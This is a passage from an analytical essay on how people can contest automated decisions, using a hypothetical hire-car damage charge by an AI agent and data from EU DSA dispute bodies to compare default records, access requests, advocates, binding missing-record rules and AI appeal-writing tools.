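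The 2022 argument applies at least as strongly to agents, since a language model can write any number of plausible explanations for one charge. It is weaker against evidence that existed before the dispute, such as a photograph, a retrieved clause or a score. A firm can withhold or forge that evidence too, but it can't choose among many equally valid versions of a photograph. A useful record would therefore consist mostly of such evidence, and someone other than the firm would decide in advance which items it must include.

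### The hire-car customer's record

Here is what she might receive in place of the two lines.

| Field | What her record would contain | What it helps her contest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Booking 7731, a number for the run, and the time of the charge | Any error, since staff and advocates can now find the log entries |
| Decision | £260 for repair and £120 for handling, with the lines from the price list | The firm's rule, if the fee is unreasonable |
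| Companies | The hire firm, the vendor and the model provider, what each one holds, and when it will delete it | Any error, since she can ask them to keep the data |
| Rule applied | The damage clause as the database returned it, with its date | Wrong input data, if it is last year's clause |
| Facts from the files | "Damage waiver declined", with the booking entry | Wrong input data |
| Statements the agent wrote | "Mark absent at pick-up", and "longer than 25 millimetres" with no measurement recorded | Wrong input data that the agent created, or a misread clause |
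| Evidence used | The pick-up and return photographs of the wheel, at full size | The agent's statements about them |
| Evidence held but not used | The previous hirer's return photographs of the same wheel | Overruling evidence |
| Score | 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75, from version 4.2 of the comparison model | Model disagreement |
| Human part | No employee saw the case before the charge | The lack of human review, a legal complaint outside the three grounds |
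| Next steps | A named contact, the deadline, and a way to send corrections | Any error |

The vendor's log would not show the previous hirer's photographs, because the agent never requested them. To fill in that row, the firm would have to compare the log with the index of its own archive. It would also need a list of records to check, such as every photograph of that wheel since the last repair. That list would work only for damage charges. For a refused insurance claim, the list might include earlier approvals and letters from the patient's doctor, so somebody would have to write a separate list for each kind of decision. An insurer that wrote its own list would have an incentive to keep it short.

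The row for the agent's statements separates what the language model wrote from what the files contain. A customer needs no technical knowledge to read "longer than 25 millimetres", see that nobody recorded a measurement, and recognise a weak point in the decision.

If an employee had approved the charge, the row on the human part would need more detail. Huang and Grote point out that when a human makes the final decision, the affected person also has to understand how the decision-maker used the software's recommendation. The record should then include what the employee saw, which at this firm might be only the half-page summary.

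One page in ordinary language would cover most of this, with the photographs and the clause attached. A second copy as a structured file would let an advocate compare hundreds of charges. Some researchers have also wanted the record to include arguments about the decision. Henin and Le Métayer's *Algocate* is an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision from a formal statement of the rules. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hard to use in practice, because someone has to write out all the rules as logic and rank the arguments by strength.

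### Access on request and what-if queries

The right of access already lets Europeans ask for much of this record. Couriers and drivers who tried it got mixed results, even with researchers helping them. Anyone making a request has to know that the right exists, work out who holds the data, prove their identity and wait. Requests would still be useful alongside a default record, because a person may want something that the template leaves out.

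Affected people have to do more to use what-if queries. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. A lawsuit followed, alleging that the test screened out people with certain mental health conditions, in his case bipolar disorder. With a few queries, Behm could have checked whether a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his condition explained the score and had no bearing on the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. He might also not have realised that his diagnosis was relevant to the test, in which case he would have used his queries to check other things.

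To help people choose, Huang and Grote suggest adding a summary of the features that matter most on average to model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's performance. They offer the whole scheme as a sketch and report no trial of it.

An agent complicates this further because its answer can vary between runs. Suppose the customer asks what the agent would have decided with a clear pick-up photograph, and it decides not to charge her. If it also doesn't charge her in 32 per cent of runs on the original file, as in the imagined test with 50 reruns, she learns little from that one answer. A reliable answer would take perhaps 50 runs for each question. Five questions would take 250 runs, plus the 50 on the original file, all on the model version that made the decision. For a £380 charge, showing her the photographs would be simpler.

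### Advocates, unions and regulators

Lawmakers could give rights directly to organisations that affected people already trust, instead of paying for the case workers that Huang and Grote suggest. The EU's Platform Work Directive does this for couriers and drivers. Platforms must inform workers' representatives about their automated systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the reasonable cost of an expert the representatives choose. Having one expert study the system once for everybody costs far less per worker than hiring an expert for each dispute.

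Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, reports on a December 2023 meeting that the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, held with lawyers and campaigners. Many had clients with apparently unfair decisions but could not learn enough about the part automation had played to begin a challenge. They said public authorities often refused freedom-of-information requests by citing harm to law enforcement, with little thought about whether harm was likely. Leslie proposes a legal duty to publish entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template for describing such tools. A lawyer could learn from an entry which system to ask about, but not how it was used in her client's case.

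Leslie also notes that authorities often settle before a case reaches court. The client gets what she wanted, but the system stays in use. An advocate who sees only one client's record may be unable to show that others had the same problem. This is an argument for letting unions and charities collect many people's records, with their consent.

Regulators can change the system itself, but slowly. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of the company's commitments legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to simplify how users challenge its decisions and to let them reach its form for reporting illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. These changes should help millions of people make complaints, but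 they don't give any of them the evidence in their own case.

An ombudsman can do both jobs on a small scale. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers, can require a bank or insurer to hand over its file, and its rules let it take a failure to do so into account. If the consumer accepts the final decision, it binds the firm. The service covers financial companies, so the hire-car customer cannot use it to complain about the hire firm.

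### When the platform sends nothing

Article 21 of the DSA lets users in the EU dispute a platform's decision before any out-of-court body certified for that type of dispute. By September 2026 there were eleven certified bodies. The bodies' decisions are not binding, but platforms have to deal with them in good faith. The disputes concern decisions made by people as well as by software, and the published figures do not separate the two.

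The largest body to publish detailed figures on missing evidence is Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin. Its procedure, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes it, works like this:

1. The user fills in a short form, free of charge, and the centre checks that it can take the case.
2. The centre asks the platform for the post, or for the last post that led to a suspension.
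3. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" for the user. Where the complaint is that the platform left a harmful post up, it may instead follow the user's link and judge the post itself.
4. If it has the content, its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, and send both sides the result.

| Dispute | Decisions | By default, without review | Platform overturned after review |
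|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | Not published | The vast majority | 35% of fewer than 150 |
| Post removed | Nearly 1,800 | About two-thirds | 52% of nearly 600 |
| Post left up after a complaint | More than 3,200 | About 1,100 | 63% of more than 2,100 |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 7,378 (72%) | 59% of 2,907 |

Users formally won 88 per cent of all decisions, in most cases because the platform had sent nothing. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Sometimes platforms told the centre they could not find the post, even when the user had provided all the details the two sides had agreed were enough to identify it. In other cases they sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text.

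User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has had a similar experience. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) examines its cases about restricted content in which the platform should have supplied that content. In 66 per cent of them, User Rights had to decide without the content, and it found for the complainant nearly every time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software. Both organisations have an interest in a system with more cases and better data links, but the figures are still hard to dismiss.

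Winning a dispute does not guarantee that the platform will act on the decision. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in about 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of Meta cases. Counting only people who got what they had asked for, the rates were 69 per cent at TikTok and under 7 per cent at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. It receives messages every week from users who feel the process has let them down.

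The numbers have since grown. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned 74 per cent of the decisions it could review. The mix of cases had changed, with many more complaints about scams, so the higher rate does not prove that platforms were getting worse. Google sent two of the more than 850 items the centre requested.

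The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study for the European Commission published on 13 November, lists how case information is exchanged and how decisions are carried out among five problem areas. It concludes that the system is working and developing but depends on better cooperation, and it recommends measures for platforms, dispute bodies and regulators. It does not judge whether any platform broke the law.

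Internal appeals reach far more people. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU have reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them directly. These reversals take effect because the platforms make them themselves.

### Making silence expensive

The DSA bodies have shown that an outsider can apply a missing-record rule cheaply, and that platforms will tolerate thousands of defeats that cost them little beyond the fee.

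When a customer disputes a card payment, her bank can reverse it through a procedure called chargeback, and the merchant must send evidence in time if it wants the money back. British banks offer this under the card networks' rules, but customers have no legal right to it. If the hire-car customer's bank accepted her dispute, the firm would have to produce its photographs or lose the £380. But the bank might be satisfied with the pick-up and return photographs, and to answer those she would still need to know about the previous hirer's photographs.

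A binding rule also changes what it pays a firm to keep. Suppose the firm's archive shows that the scratch was old:

- If a missing record counts against the customer, the firm keeps £380 by losing the photographs and refunds her if it produces them.
- If a missing record counts against the firm, it refunds her either way, so losing them gains nothing. When the photographs show new damage, it has a reason to keep them safe.

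The remaining temptation is to forge a record, which is where tamper-evident logs and outside copies of their hashes become useful.

The rule would reverse correct decisions whenever an honest firm lost its files, and a customer could wait until the deletion date and then complain. Limiting the rule to a fixed period, and requiring the firm to keep the file for that long, would deal with the second problem. Reversing correct decisions is more serious when people other than the firm bear the consequences. Among the suspensions that Appeals Centre Europe could review, the platform was right about two times in three. If it was right as often in the rest, a binding default would restore many accounts that had broken the rules, including some scammers' accounts. The rate may have been different, since the platform decided which files to send. Automatic reversal is easier to defend for a scratched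 wheel, where a refund harms only the firm. When the record of an account suspension is missing, a person could instead decide the case afresh, with the account open in the meantime unless there is a specific danger.

### The objections

Only the score, the threshold and the version number in the hire-car table might give away trade secrets, although institutions make that claim about the whole record. The vendor did not invent the photographs, the clause or the price list. In the EU, a regulator or a court has to weigh a secrecy claim over the other three fields, and the vendor could send those to the reviewer alone. The customer would then lose model disagreement as a ground for contesting the decision, but she could hardly use it by herself anyway.

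The worry about gaming is more substantial. Huang and Grote concede that people who understand how a model decides can change their behaviour to get the result they want, and that this is easier for people who are already privileged. A customer who knows that the comparison model relies on a clear view of the rim could return the car with mud on its wheels. The risk depends on which part of the record she sees. Photographs of her own wheel give her nothing to exploit next time, but a list of the signals a platform uses to detect scams would help scammers. An institution can disclose the evidence in a case and withhold the detection method, provided an independent reviewer sees both. Blanket refusals like those Leslie's lawyers described withhold the evidence as well.

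Other people's privacy came up early in the DSA disputes. According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, YouTube said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the safeguards needed to share users' data. The two later concluded a data-sharing agreement, and the first items arrived. Yet Google, which owns YouTube, sent almost nothing over the following year, so either the agreement did not settle the matter or privacy was not the main obstacle. The hire-car firm can easily protect the previous hirer by cropping that person's photographs to the wheel and removing the name and booking number. Privacy is harder to protect when a rejected job applicant wants to compare herself with the person who got the job, because she is asking for someone else's personal history. An advocate or a court would have to examine the records on her behalf.

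Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, who work with the industry group Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, object that platforms pay for every DSA dispute, even those they win (*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, 2026). They cite a laboratory game from 2018 and 2019 in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec imitated content moderation. Adding an outside reviewer made the platforms' decisions more accurate when the reviewer's decision was binding and complainants paid a slightly painful fee that was refunded if they won.

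The DSA dropped the first condition and made the fee optional and small. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that charges loses business to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee and never charged it, and Hungary's body cut its fee of about €10 to zero in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity, and they want research before the flaw becomes fatal. But the experiment supports binding decisions just as much as it supports fees. A fee would also discourage people who can't be sure how strong their case is because the platform holds the evidence.

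The cost of a default record is easier to estimate because institutions would send it only with adverse decisions. By Hertz's own figures, the company would send fewer than three records for every 100 cars it scans. The agent already handles most of the information the record would contain. The expensive parts would be searching the archive for evidence the agent did not use and paying someone to read the replies.

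Some philosophers, such as Grote and Paulo, doubt that lay people could interpret the information. This doubt is a strong objection to sending the raw log. The table above was an attempt at a version customers could read, and it could be tested by giving it to fifty renters and counting how many found the rainy photograph.

### AI tools that write the appeal

People can now get a language model to read a refusal notice, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal letter. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents this as patients fighting back against insurers that use AI to deny care. The same tools can write an access request that names the images, scores and retrieved text and cites the right article, and they can set a reminder for the deadline. This removes a barrier for people who are ill or writing in a second language.

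It is harder to say how much these tools raise the chance of winning. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 80 per cent of appealed refusals in 2024, so a tool that advertised an 80 per cent success rate might be adding nothing. Measuring its effect would require comparing appeals of similar refusals with and without it. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000.

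The gain may come from people who would otherwise not have appealed. If a tool doubled the number of appeals, the new cases might be weaker, so the success rate could fall even as more wrong refusals were corrected. An institution that reported only its reversal rate would then seem to be improving.

Bad letters also waste time. In 2025 Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes over dismissals, dealt with a worker's claim, prepared with ChatGPT, that came more than two years after the 21-day deadline. The commissioner criticised the tool's part in it. Neither this case nor the growth in disputes at the DSA bodies is enough to show that AI is flooding tribunals. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025 and has since more than doubled its review team, but it had also begun to cover new platforms and suspended accounts, and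 it does not count complaints written with AI. Part of the increase came from organisations, including a non-profit that filed hundreds of disputes over racist comments after a single Champions League match. The centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 of these that it had reviewed by the time of its report, so a large number of complaints arriving at once can be well founded.

A tool would do little for the hire-car customer while the records stay closed. It would have only the two-line notice, her contract and perhaps her own photographs. It could write a courteous, well-argued letter demanding proof, and the firm's agent could decline in a similar letter, but the exchange would not show when the car was scratched. If she had no photographs, the tool might even make her case worse by inventing a detail about the car's condition.

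With access to the record, the same tool becomes much more useful. It could compare the clause on file with the one she signed, find that the agent recorded a blurred rim as "absent", and list the photographs the agent never requested. This also weakens the objection that records are too technical, since the tool can do some of the reading that would otherwise need a case worker. But her personal data would pass through yet another company, and she would have to check the tool's output against the photographs before sending anything.

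### What each proposal asks of the affected person

| Proposal | What she has to do | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record sent with the notice | Open it, spot the error and reply | DSA statements of reasons, usually without the evidence |
| Access on request | Know the right, find the holder, prove who she is, wait and interpret the reply | Replies to all nine requests in Belgium and about ten of 35 in Spain, with researchers helping |
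| What-if queries | Guess what went wrong, choose a few questions and understand the answers | None |
| Advocate or union | Find one willing to act, and share private facts | Successful appeals and reinstated workers, in small studies |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Complain, and possibly wait years | Binding changes at Meta after 31 months |
| Institution loses without a record | Contest in time | 7,378 default decisions at one body, many with no effect |

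A binding rule on missing records requires the least evidence from the affected person, but she still has to start the dispute. A record sent to her by default gives her a reason to start it. The two work better together because she can see when a field in a fixed list is empty, and under the rule the empty field counts against the firm.

Neither would have helped Patti Jo Cahoo, whose fraud questionnaire went to an online account she had stopped checking. For someone in her position, the timing of the institution's action matters more. The hire firm could send the record first, confirm that it had arrived, and wait 14 days before taking the £380. It would then have to ask customers who objected for the money, and a customer who missed the message would at least see the charge on her card after the firm had tried to reach her.
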